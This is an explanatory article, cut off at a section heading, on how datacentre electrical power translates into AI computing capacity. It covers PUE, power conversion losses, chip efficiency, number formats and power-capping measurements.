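# Whether More Electrical Power Still Means More AI Computing Capacity

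## What it means for electrical power to become computing capacity

Artificial intelligence systems run on specialised computer chips, which need electricity. An AI datacentre is a building or campus full of these chips, and the largest now need as much power as a city. Companies usually describe a planned datacentre by its electrical power, in megawatts or gigawatts, and forecasters often treat those figures as a measure of future computing capacity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI hardware, names power as the most important metric to watch. Using power as a measure is reasonable because chips cannot run without it, and because outsiders can often estimate a site's power from satellite photographs of its cooling equipment but cannot count the chips inside.

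Only some of a site's electricity runs AI calculations. Some also goes to cooling, network switches, ordinary processors and AI chips that are waiting for data. Whether more power brings proportionally more computing depends on whether the share going to these other uses changes as power is added. How much more capable a model becomes with more computing is a separate question.

### Watts, chips and operations

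Watts measure how fast energy flows, and watt-hours measure how much has flowed. A 10-watt bulb left on for an hour uses 10 watt-hours. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. The bulb uses that much in under four minutes. A datacentre that draws 1 gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts or a billion watts) for a whole year, or 8,760 hours, uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, about as much as Seattle uses in a year.

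Annual energy use can also be converted to average power. The International Energy Agency's update *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that datacentres of every kind, most of them not built for AI, used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. That is an average of about 55 GW over the year.

Power draw is the power a site uses at a given moment or on average over a period, while power capacity is the most it is able to use. When a company announces a gigawatt, it nearly always means capacity. Epoch AI puts average draw at large AI datacentres at 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Draw can also change quickly, and the IEA reports repeated swings of more than half the rated server load within a second.

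Most AI computation runs on accelerators, which are chips designed for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The basic step is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP counts operations and FLOP/s counts operations per second, just as watt-hours measure energy and watts measure the rate of using it.

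Accelerators vary a good deal in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. The H100, an Nvidia GPU, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives its maximum speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which are short and imprecise but good enough for much of AI. One H100-equivalent is that much rated speed. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These are theoretical speeds. Nvidia normally quotes double the speed that applies to most uses, because its figure assumes the chip can skip over zeros in the data, so analysts have to halve it.

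Developers use accelerators mainly for training and inference. Training uses data to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference runs the trained model to produce output. On Ostrovsky's figures, training a recent frontier model takes around 10²⁶ operations and producing one answer takes around 10¹⁴, so a training run uses about as many operations as a trillion answers.

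Both jobs consist largely of parallel work, which many processors can split up and do at the same time, as a hundred clerks can each add up a different column of figures. In serial work, each step needs the result of the step before, so only one clerk could work at a time. A chatbot's answer is partly serial because each new word depends on the words already written, but the arithmetic behind any one word is highly parallel, and the same chips can serve many users at once. The distinction matters because extra power mostly runs extra chips and does much less to make each chip faster, and an extra chip helps only if there is work to give it.

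### From site power to useful arithmetic

The following identity tracks electricity from the grid connection to the arithmetic:

useful FLOP/s = site power ÷ PUE × accelerators' share of IT power × rated FLOP/s per accelerator watt × utilisation

Site power is all the electrical power a datacentre can draw, including cooling and conversion losses. IT power is the part available to the computing equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is site power divided by IT power, so a PUE of 1.0 means no overhead. The accelerators' share is the fraction of IT power that goes to the accelerators rather than to ordinary processors, network switches and other supporting hardware. Rated FLOP/s per accelerator watt is a chip's rated peak speed divided by its thermal design power, which is roughly the most power it can draw for a sustained period. Utilisation is the share of that rated speed that does useful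 work. In training, engineers call it model FLOP utilisation (MFU).

Here is an invented site, with round numbers:

| Factor | Assumed value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Site power | 140 MW | 140 MW |
| PUE | 1.4 | 100 MW of IT power |
| Accelerators' share of IT power | 60% | 60 MW, enough for 60,000 chips of 1,000 watts each |
| Rated speed per accelerator watt | 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s on paper |
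| Utilisation | 40% | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP/s |

If the whole site worked on one training run of 10²⁶ operations, the run would take about 12 days and use about 40 gigawatt-hours at full draw. The site holds about 121,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that measures rated speed and so leaves out utilisation, the last factor in the identity. The overheads in the example are close to real ones. Accelerators take 43% of site power in the table, and Epoch AI estimates that they take about 40% at peak operation.

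Engineers were splitting datacentre efficiency into a chain of ratios well before the AI boom. Lecture slides from the University of Rochester (2013) multiply one ratio for delivering power to the IT equipment by another for delivering it to the computers inside. AI analysts often work in the opposite direction, from chips to power. Epoch AI's *Estimation* calculates the power a cluster needs by multiplying the number of chips by their thermal design power, an overhead for the rest of the system, and PUE.

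The identity holds by definition, so it can't by itself show that power and computing move together, but it does locate the source of a change. If a site's useful computing doubles while its power stays the same, at least one of the other four factors has improved, and we can investigate which.

This calculation is easy to misuse by mixing power capacity with average draw. If the first term is capacity, the hours when chips sit idle must be counted as lower utilisation in the last term. If the first term is average draw, it already reflects much of that idle time, so counting it again under utilisation would be a mistake. PUE has the same ambiguity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes peak PUE, the ratio of total facility power capacity to IT power capacity, from ordinary PUE, which compares energy use over a period. Peak PUE should be slightly higher because cooling needs the most power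 on hot summer days.

### How much AI power there is

World AI datacentre capacity stood at about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI calculated this figure by multiplying the number of chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold by each chip's thermal design power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networks, cooling and other loads. It represents the power needed to run all those chips at full load at once. Actual draw was lower, and some of the chips may not yet have been installed. The same chips add up to more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which works out to very roughly 2 kilowatts of site power per H100-equivalent.

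The biggest sites have reached about 1 GW of IT power. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle, an Amazon site for Anthropic, first at about 1,037 MW, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 MW. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW. These outside estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so New Carlisle could plausibly have anywhere from 740 to 1,450 MW.

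A site with less power can have more computing capacity. Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, has a fifth less IT power than New Carlisle, but Epoch AI puts its computing capacity about a quarter higher, at 1.02 million H100-equivalents compared with 818,000.

Epoch AI does not know which chips most sites contain. It infers the type from what the owner was acquiring about a quarter earlier, then calculates the number of chips from the IT power. The resulting computing totals are useful for sizing a site, but they can't be used to test whether computing keeps pace with power, because the calculation assumes that it does for any given type of chip.

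### Average return, next watt and binding constraint

Someone who asks whether more power still means more computing could be asking how much computing a watt yields on average, how much the next watt adds, or whether power is what limits computing at all. These questions can lead to different conclusions, and mistaking one for another causes a good deal of confusion.

The average is computing divided by power, and it means little unless we know where the power is measured. The invented site gets 4 × 10¹² rated FLOP/s per watt of accelerator power but only about 7 × 10¹¹ useful FLOP/s per watt of site power. Both figures are correct, although the first is nearly six times the second.

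For the next watt the right measure is the power elasticity of computing, the percentage rise in useful computing that goes with a one per cent rise in power. With C for useful computing and P for power, it is

d ln C / d ln P = (dC/dP) ÷ (C/P)

where ln is the natural logarithm, and a small change in the logarithm of a quantity is its proportional change. The right-hand side is the return on the next watt divided by the average return. An elasticity of 1 means proportional growth. At 0.5, a 10% rise in power brings about 5% more computing.

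If PUE, the accelerators' share, rated speed per watt and utilisation all stay the same as a site grows, the elasticity is exactly 1. If the 140 MW site instead doubles to 280 MW and its utilisation falls from 40% to 36% because the chips spend longer waiting for one another, computing grows by a factor of 1.8. The elasticity over that step is ln 1.8 ÷ ln 2, or about 0.85.

Average computing per watt can rise while the gain from an additional watt falls, so the average alone can mislead. Suppose a company has 100 MW of power and 100 units of computing, and each extra megawatt would add one unit. It replaces all its chips with new ones that are twice as efficient and now gets 200 units from the same 100 MW. But its network is nearly full, so the next megawatt of chips would add only 0.8 units. Computing per watt has doubled, while the gain from the next megawatt has dropped by a fifth and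 the elasticity has fallen from 1 to 0.4.

OpenAI's power went from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that its computing grew about 17-fold over the same two years. Dividing the logarithm of the growth in computing by the logarithm of the growth in power gives an elasticity of roughly 1.26, or about 1.26% more computing for each 1% more power. This ratio can't separate the effect of the added power from that of the newer chips OpenAI was getting throughout the period. An elasticity is informative about power only if the type of chip is held fixed, or if the analyst states that it isn't.

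The number of chips matters just as much. If every accelerator at a site already runs at full power, another megawatt adds no computing capacity until more accelerators are installed. So an elasticity near 1 applies when operators can also get and install the chips, servers and cooling needed to use the added power.

The binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits output, so that more of the other inputs adds nothing. If a site has 100 MW of IT power but only enough chips to use 60 MW, the elasticity of its computing capacity with respect to power is zero, however efficient its chips are, because 40 MW is already unused. Something like this happens in practice. The IEA notes that datacentres often oversize their grid connections at first and fill up with servers gradually, and it expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which accelerators need, to last until at least the end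 of 2027. Power is the binding constraint when an operator has accelerators in a warehouse and no grid connection to run them on. Each megawatt the operator obtains then adds computing capacity, until all the accelerators are in use.

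## How much of a site's electricity reaches the chips

About 60% of the electricity at a fully loaded AI datacentre does not reach the accelerators. Some is lost as heat each time the voltage changes, and the rest runs cooling and other equipment.

### From the grid to the chip

The grid delivers alternating current (AC) at thousands of volts, while a chip needs direct current (DC) at about one volt. Lee, Wojda and colleagues (2026) describe the usual path between them in *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers*. A transformer first lowers the voltage to 480 volts in the United States or 400 in Europe and Asia. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which has batteries to cover a grid failure, and on to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Power supplies in each rack convert it to DC at about 48 volts, and converters beside the chips lower that to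 about one volt.

A central UPS wastes power because it converts AC to DC for the batteries and then back again. In an account of one of its early datacentre designs, Facebook put the UPS loss at 6–12%, the transformer loss at 2%, and all electrical losses in a traditional datacentre at 21–27%. Those figures predate the AI boom, and newer equipment probably loses less.

*How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (Joshi, Alenezi and colleagues, 2026) uses manufacturers' efficiency curves to calculate the losses at each step inside the rack. In its example, the rack draws 5,534 watts at its inlet to deliver 5,000 watts to the chip. Of the 534 watts lost, 342 are lost in the last step, which lowers the voltage from about 50 volts to 1.

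| Step | Share of incoming power lost | How PUE counts the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, grid voltage to 480 V | About 2% (older figure) | Overhead |
| Central UPS, AC to DC and back | 6–12% (older figure) | Overhead |
| Rack power supply, 240 V AC to 400 V DC | 1.5% | IT power |
| Rack converter, 400 V to about 50 V | 2% | IT power |
| Regulators, about 50 V to 1 V | 6.4% | IT power |

Cooling and lighting draw electricity from a branch off this path, and PUE counts that electricity as overhead. But PUE counts all electricity that enters the computing equipment as IT power, including what the rack's power supplies lose as heat and what the server fans use. A site with an excellent PUE of 1.1 can therefore lose a tenth of its IT power before it reaches the chips.

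### What takes the other 60%

Epoch AI's December 2025 breakdown uses the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. For every watt of GPU power, the whole server needs 1.53 watts. Including supporting computers and the switches between servers multiplies that by 1.14, and including cooling and the rest of the building multiplies it by a peak PUE of 1.4. The result is 2.44 watts of site power per watt of GPU power, so the GPUs' share is 1 ÷ 2.44, or 41%.

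The other parts of the servers take about 22% of site power, IT equipment outside the servers takes 9%, and cooling, conversion losses and lighting take 29%. This is a calculation for one popular design at full load, and Epoch AI warns that real sites may differ.

Some published shares are higher. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* puts GPUs at 50–60% of the energy used by hyperscale datacentres, the very large sites that companies such as Google and Amazon run. Brookings puts all servers at around 75% for hyperscale sites built for AI, whereas Epoch AI's breakdown implies 63%. Differences in PUE explain most of the disagreement. With a PUE of 1.2 instead of 1.4, the same calculation gives 48% for GPUs and 73% for servers. At 1.09, the average Google reported for its datacentres in 2025, the GPUs' share is 53%.

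The share of power that reaches the chips also depends on server design. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper Epoch AI prepared for EPRI, the power industry's research institute, reports that a common server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts for each 700-watt chip. GPUs therefore account for about 55% of that server's power, compared with 65% in the GB200 rack.

### Peak PUE and annual PUE

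Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence about a particular site. Hot weather makes peak PUE higher than annual PUE, and the difference matters when an operator decides how many chips to install.

Suppose a site has a PUE of 1.3 on the hottest afternoon of the year and 1.15 over the year as a whole. A 130 MW grid connection can then support 100 MW of IT equipment. If that equipment runs steadily all year, the site draws 115 MW on average and leaves 15 MW unused. The operator can't use that 15 MW for more chips, because they would overload the connection on the hottest afternoon. The number of chips a site can hold is therefore limited by its peak PUE, even though its electricity bill depends on the annual figure.

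The 1.4 default could be somewhat low as a peak figure. Epoch AI got it by averaging 1.44, from the Uptime Institute's sample of datacentres above 30 MW, and 1.35, from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis for a typical site with Nvidia chips. The 1.44 is an average PUE, so the matching peak is probably a little higher. Peak PUE also varies with climate and equipment, and tends to be higher when a site is cooled with outside air than when it is cooled by evaporating water.

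### A 1 GW budget

These multipliers are enough to estimate how many GPUs a gigawatt of site power can run.

| Stage | Divide by | Power remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Site power | | 1,000 MW |
| IT power | 1.4 | 714 MW |
| Servers | 1.14 | 627 MW |
| GPUs | 1.53 | 410 MW |

Each GB200 NVL72 rack needs 132 kilowatts, so 627 MW runs about 4,750 racks, which hold about 342,000 GPUs drawing roughly 1,200 watts each. Each GPU is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers, so the site has the computing capacity of around 860,000 H100s. A hyperscaler with a peak PUE of 1.2 could run about 399,000 GPUs on the same connection, 17% more.

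Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that 10 GW would support about 51,000 of these racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. Multiplying the budget above by ten gives 3.4 million GPUs, about 7% fewer. Both calculations use the same 132-kilowatt rack, but the article multiplies by 1.10 for other IT equipment and by 1.35 for PUE, while the budget uses 1.14 and 1.4. Each difference accounts for about half of the gap.

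The two estimates use the same rack rating, so their agreement can't confirm it. A construction plan is a better check. EPRI describes the plan for OpenAI's Abilene site as 1.2 GW with 400,000 Blackwell GPUs, and the budget gives 410,000 for the same power. The plan's figures are too rounded to check the budget to within a few per cent, but they would have revealed an error of even a quarter in the overheads.

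### Why capacity exceeds draw

The budget is based on every chip running at full power, but average draw is only 60–80% of capacity. The gap comes from idle time and maintenance, and also from rated power being a maximum. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers average about 70% of their rated power. The operator still has to provide enough power for when all the servers are busy. Uptime Institute's *Capacity allocation and the next generation of AI-era KPIs* (2026) notes that training clusters often run near their peak for long periods, while inference varies more, as traditional computing does.

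Operators also install spare electrical equipment so that one failure doesn't stop the site. *800 VDC Architecture*, an Nvidia white paper by Huntington and Tu, describes a common arrangement called four-to-make-three. Four 1.6 MW units supply a group of racks that needs 4.8 MW, so any three can carry the load and a quarter of the installed capacity is spare. Full duplication, known as 2N, leaves half the capacity spare. Spare units cost money and take up floor space, but they don't by themselves use up the grid connection, which has to carry only the load.

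Training creates a further need for headroom because thousands of accelerators calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls in step. If 1,000 racks each varied independently by 20% around their average, their ups and downs would largely cancel and the total would vary by only about 0.6%, because the relative swing shrinks with the square root of the number of racks. If all the racks vary in step, the total varies by the full 20%.

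These swings also waste some electricity, since power converters are less efficient at low load. Joshi and colleagues modelled a load that alternates every half-second between 5,000 and 510 watts. Efficiency from rack to chip was 89.45%, compared with 90.96% for a steady load with the same average, so the same work took about 1.7% more electricity. The simulated swing is severe, but the calculation leaves out any extra losses in the transformer and UPS.

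A more serious difficulty is that grid operators limit how fast a large site may change its draw. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) surveys these rules and reports limits of 10 MW a minute in Alberta and 60 MW a minute in Denmark. A 1 GW site would need 50 minutes to change its draw by half in Alberta and more than 8 minutes in Denmark. Server loads can change by half within a second, so the site has to absorb the swings before they reach the grid.

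### Fitting more chips behind the same connection

Operators can use some of the idle capacity by installing more equipment than the site could run at full power at once, which engineers call oversubscription. Suppose 100 MW is available for servers and each rack draws up to 132 kW. If the operator plans for every rack to draw its maximum at the same time, the site can hold 757 racks. If measurements show that the racks' combined draw never exceeds 85% of their combined maximum, the operator can install 891, or 18% more. The connection has to carry the peak draw, so an average draw of 70% would not justify installing 43% more racks.

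Oversubscription needs a safeguard for the rare moments when every rack is busy, usually software that caps the power of individual chips. Oversubscription works best for inference and mixed work, since those loads seldom peak together, while a single large training run leaves much less power unused.

If energy storage supplies the peaks of synchronised swings and recharges in the troughs, the equipment upstream only has to provide close to the average power. In the load that Joshi and colleagues modelled, the average is 2,755 watts and the peak is 5,000, so perfect smoothing would cut the upstream capacity needed by 45%.

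Flattening that half-second swing requires about 1,100 joules of storage for each 5 kilowatts of peak load. The power supplies that Huntington and Tu describe hold 1,200 joules for each 18.3 kilowatts, less than a third as much per kilowatt. At that rating they could flatten swings of about 0.15 seconds each way. Slower swings need batteries, and Nvidia's first rack design has an optional set that can supply 80 kilowatts for a minute. NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* also describes using capacitors for fast swings and batteries for slower ones.

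Batteries in the racks can also replace the central UPS and its double conversion. Lee and colleagues estimate that this could save about 10% of the energy used in power delivery. Facebook made the same change in its early design.

The storage figures are equipment ratings and engineering estimates, so they don't measure how much more computing an operator actually gets. Measuring that would require knowing how many racks were added without enlarging the site's power connection, and how much capping their power slowed them down, if at all.

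### Liquid cooling, higher voltage and the floor under PUE

Racks outside AI commonly use about 10 kilowatts, while a GB200 rack uses more than 100. Air can't carry that much heat away from such a small space, so modern AI datacentres run liquid through metal plates attached to the chips, as Epoch AI explains. The liquid passes its heat to water, and chillers then expel it outdoors, either through cooling towers that evaporate water or by blowing outside air over their coils. Epoch AI notes that air-cooled and water-cooled chillers differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two, so liquid cooling at the chip doesn't guarantee a low PUE for the building.

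PUE can even rise when liquid cooling saves electricity. For example, a site with 100 MW of IT power, including server fans, and 25 MW of overhead has a PUE of 1.25. If liquid cooling removes 6 MW of fan power from the servers and adds 1 MW of pump power to the overhead, the site draws 120 MW for the same computing, a saving of 4%, but its PUE rises to 120 ÷ 94, or about 1.28.

Raising the voltage also saves power. Current is power divided by voltage, so a 1 MW rack would need about 20,000 amperes at 48 volts but 1,250 at 800. Heat loss in a conductor rises with the square of the current, so 48 volts is impractical for very large racks. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that distributing 800-volt direct current through the building could cut copper use by up to 45% and raise overall efficiency by up to 5%, mainly by removing conversion steps. In the 1 GW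 budget, a full 5% gain would power about 17,000 more GPUs.

Most sites will not see that gain soon. NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* states that most AI datacentres were designed for AC. The first 800-volt racks arrived in the second half of 2026 and still take AC from the building. Units that supply whole rows of racks are due in 2027. Huntington and Tu expect the next generation of equipment for converting grid voltage directly to 800 volts towards 2029. PUE can mislead here too, because moving a conversion from the rack to the building means its loss is counted as overhead instead of IT power.

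PUE has little further to fall. According to figures EPRI cites, the industry average fell from 2.2 in 2010 to 1.55 in 2022, which gave a typical site about 42% more IT power from the same connection. By definition, PUE can't go below 1. Removing all overhead would add 40% to the IT power of a site at 1.4, but only 20% at 1.2 and 9% at Google's 1.09. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that the major AI labs are starting in efficient cloud datacentres, so they have already had the largest of these gains. Lowering PUE also gives a site only a one-time increase in computing per watt. After that, doubling the site's power still only doubles its IT power.

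## Why parallel work gets more computing from each watt

A processor's power use rises faster than its clock speed, so many slow processors do more arithmetic per watt than a few fast ones. This only helps with work that can be split among processors, and the arithmetic in neural networks splits very well.

### Why speed costs so much power

A processor contains billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and the wires that connect them. Each time a circuit switches on and off again, it fills with electric charge and empties, and an energy of C × V² turns into heat. C is the capacitance, or how much charge the circuit holds per volt, and V is the supply voltage. Multiplying by the clock frequency f, the number of steps the chip takes each second, gives the power:

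P ≈ C·V²·f + leakage

C covers only the circuits that switch in a typical step, so it depends on what the chip is computing and on the data it processes. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the share of a chip's transistors that switch at around 10%. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) found that a GPU could draw up to 100 watts more with random numbers than with constant ones, because random numbers make more transistors switch. Leakage is current that flows through transistors whether or not they are switching.

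A faster clock requires a higher voltage because circuits have less time to charge their wires, which takes more current, and transistors pass more current at a higher voltage. If voltage rises in proportion to clock speed, switching power rises with the cube of clock speed, so running a chip 10% faster takes 33% more power. Increasing power by 10% makes the chip only about 3% faster, a power elasticity of one-third. Using the extra power to run more chips gives an elasticity close to 1, as long as there is work for them.

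By the same rule, two chips running at 80% of full voltage and frequency use 2 × 0.8³ = 1.02 times the power of one chip at full speed. Together they do 1.6 times the work if it can be divided between them, but this requires buying twice as much silicon.

Real savings are smaller because some of a chip's power doesn't depend on its clock speed. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The xPU-athalon* that idle Nvidia and AMD GPUs draw about 20% of their rated power. If that 20% stays constant at lower clock speeds, the two slower chips together use 1.22 times the power of the fast one, and the gain in work per watt falls from 56% to 31%.

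### The end of Dennard scaling

Until the mid-2000s, chipmakers could raise clock speeds without this penalty because each generation of transistors ran at a lower voltage than the last. This pattern is called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. Suppose a transistor's dimensions and voltage all shrink to 0.7 times their old values. Its capacitance also falls to 0.7 times its old value, and it can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power becomes 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half what it was, and its area also halves. Twice as many transistors then fit on the chip, each running 1.4 times as fast, while the chip's total power stays the same. The faster transistors sped up serial programs without anyone having to rewrite them.

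Dennard scaling ended when voltage could no longer fall. A transistor never turns off completely. Even in an ideal one at room temperature, a 60-millivolt drop in the voltage that holds it off lets ten times as much current leak through. According to figures that Ho and colleagues cite, leakage was about 0.01% of switching power when the smallest features on a chip were 1 micrometre wide, and about 10% when they were 0.1 micrometres wide. Later transistor designs leak far less, but supply voltage is still around 0.7 volts.

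Transistors kept shrinking, but chipmakers could no longer raise clock speeds much without overheating the chip, so more power no longer made serial programs much faster. Chipmakers put several processors on each chip instead, but many programs could not divide their work among them, according to New Space Economy's *The Long Tug of War Between Computing Power and Energy* (2026). Some chips also had more transistors than their power budget could switch at once, so part of the chip, called dark silicon, had to stay off. The energy efficiency of processors at peak output had doubled every 1.6 years up to 2000, according to Electronic Design's *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency* (2016), but that growth slowed too.

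This is the clearest past case of added power failing to bring added computing, but it affected only programs that run on a single processor, while parallel programs kept getting faster. An H100's clock stays below 2 GHz, but the chip can complete about 540,000 16-bit operations per cycle. Forecasters in 2010 who judged by how fast a single processor ran one program would have concluded that more power no longer brought much more computing, which would have been wrong for AI.

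### Matrix multiplication and the cost of moving data

Most of a neural network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and each entry in the product of two matrices combines one row of the first with one column of the second. No entry in the product depends on any other, so thousands of circuits can compute different entries at the same time.

Matrix multiplication also reuses its data many times. Multiplying two grids of n × n numbers takes about 2n³ operations but involves only 3n² numbers, including those in the answer. If n is 4,096, that is 137 billion operations on 50 million numbers. At two bytes per number, the chip does about 1,400 operations for each byte.

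The reuse saves energy because moving a number can cost far more than calculating with it. These are rough costs from Ho and colleagues, who give the movement figures per bit:

| What happens to one 16-bit number | Energy (trillionths of a joule) | Compared with one operation |
|---|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation | 0.15 | 1 |
| A trip across the chip | 10 | 64 times |
| A trip to or from the main memory | 80 | 530 times |

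If every number in the example makes one trip to or from memory, the arithmetic takes about five times as much energy as those trips. But when the same grid is multiplied by a single column of numbers, each number in the grid takes part in only two operations, and the trips to memory take about 270 times as much energy as the arithmetic. A language model writing one answer at a time mostly does this second kind of multiplication, because it reads through its parameters again for every word.

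A chip's arithmetic circuits can also sit idle while they wait for data. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, calculate that Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, must perform about 206 operations for each byte it reads from memory to keep those circuits busy. If it performs fewer, memory limits its speed and a faster clock makes little difference.

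A chip can also sit idle when its work is made of many small steps, because it has to wait for each step to start. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* compares models on Nvidia's B200 and B300 GPUs. An image model made of a few large matrix multiplications used the full power budget of both chips, while another used 36% of the B300's.

Chip designers try to keep data close to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Cerebras builds one chip out of a whole silicon wafer, so that data can travel long distances without leaving it. This surely saves energy. Golden and colleagues report that sending data between H100 chips takes tens of thousands of times more energy per byte than moving it within the wafer, but that ratio is unreliable because the formula they print for energy divides power by time when it should multiply them.

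### Number formats

Using fewer bits for each number saves energy on both arithmetic and moving data. Halving the bits halves the data to move and cuts the circuitry in a simple multiplier to about a quarter, because the multiplier multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other. An H100's rated speed therefore depends heavily on the number format. The 32-bit, 19-bit and 16-bit speeds here come from Epoch AI's hardware data.

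| Format on an H100 | Trillion operations a second | Trillion per second per watt, at 700 W |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, general-purpose circuits | 67 | 0.1 |
| 19-bit, matrix circuits | 490 | 0.7 |
| 16-bit, matrix circuits | 989 | 1.4 |
| 8-bit, matrix circuits | 1,979 | 2.8 |
| 8-bit, assuming the chip skips zeros | 3,958 | 5.7 |

The same chip at the same power has performance ratings that differ by a factor of 59. Most of the first increase comes from circuits that only multiply matrices, and neural networks do benefit from it, but most models gain nothing from the last doubling.

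A change of number format can look like better hardware. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, double the 989 in the table, because the figure assumes that the chip skips zeros. Comparing an old chip's 16-bit figure with a new chip's 8-bit figure credits the new chip with a doubling in speed that the old one may also have been able to get from 8-bit operations. Epoch AI finds that the rated 16-bit speed of AI chips grew 36% a year.

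Moving from 16 bits to 8 produces more useful computing if the resulting model is just as good. The gain is usually smaller than the rated one because some calculations still need 16 bits. Suppose 80% of a training run's operations move to 8 bits and run twice as fast, while the rest stay at 16. The run takes 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 of its former time, a speed-up of 1.67 instead of 2. If the model also needs 10% more training at the lower precision to reach the same quality, the speed-up drops to about 1.5.

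Designers also can't keep halving the number of bits indefinitely. Going from 16 bits to 4 takes two halvings, and two more would leave a single bit.

### What power caps show

Operators can cap a GPU's power, which makes the GPU lower its clock speed whenever it would otherwise exceed the cap. Measuring its output at different caps shows how much the last few hundred watts add. Mayr and colleagues (2026), in *AI Application Benchmarking*, ran this test with Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on servers with four GPUs. They measured output by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

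| Chip and job | Tokens per second at 700 W | At 400 W | Throughput kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, training | 30,271 | 24,853 | 82% |
| H200, training | 34,107 | 22,286 | 65% |
| H100, inference | 2,191 | 1,833 | 84% |
| H200, inference | 2,418 | 1,804 | 75% |

A 400-watt cap is 43% below the full rating. If power rose with the cube of speed, the chips would keep 83% of their throughput, very close to what the H100 kept. The H200 kept less, probably because of its faster memory. Under a cap, both GPUs slow their arithmetic circuits and leave the memory at full speed. Ujeniya and colleagues found that the H200's memory draws up to about 220 watts in memory-heavy work, compared with about 125 for the H100's, so the H200 has less power left for arithmetic.

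A power cap can also be too low, which reduces throughput per watt. Reducing the H100's limit from 300 to 200 watts cut power by a third but cut inference throughput by 47%. Training throughput per watt peaked at 400 watts on the H100 and 500 watts on the H200.

The H100s in these tests had slower memory than the common version, which may have made them unusually tolerant of power caps. A larger set of training measurements suggests a more modest saving. In *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) made 131 training runs on up to 32 H200s. The percentage cut in power was 1.10 to 2.67 times the percentage loss in throughput.

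For models that use all their parameters for every token, the median ratio was 1.27, so a 10% cut in power reduced throughput by about 8%. The H200 training result in the table gives almost the same ratio, 1.24. The median was 2.10 for fine-tuning jobs on models that use only some of their parameters for each token, because those jobs depend more on memory. The researchers work for Emerald AI, a company that helps datacentres vary their power use, so they have an interest in finding that power caps reduce throughput only slightly, but the loss they found in ordinary training isn't especially small.

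How much a power cap slows inference depends on how many requests the chip handles at once. Ma and colleagues tested small models on an H200 rated at 700 watts. While writing answers, the chip usually drew less than 300 watts, and even a 280-watt cap changed throughput by less than 3%, because the chip was mostly waiting for memory or for the next step to start. When it wrote long answers to many requests at once, the same cap cut throughput by up to 44%. Their software left more idle gaps between steps than a well-tuned service would, so caps would probably slow such a service more than these tests suggest.

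*Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that on a server with two of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, a 400-watt cap did not reduce throughput when the server handled one request at a time. At 300 watts, throughput fell to less than a third of its uncapped level.

Lowering the clock speed directly can save power that a power cap doesn't. Ma and colleagues used this method to cut the energy used to generate answers by up to 32%, with less than 1% loss of throughput. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) reports similar results for reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and then trains on them. When each stage had its own GPUs, each group spent part of its time waiting for the other while still running at nearly full clock speed. Slowing the clocks cut GPU energy per token by up to 28%, with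 a 0.4% loss of throughput. When the same GPUs did both jobs, the savings were 5–12%.

### When to run more chips more slowly

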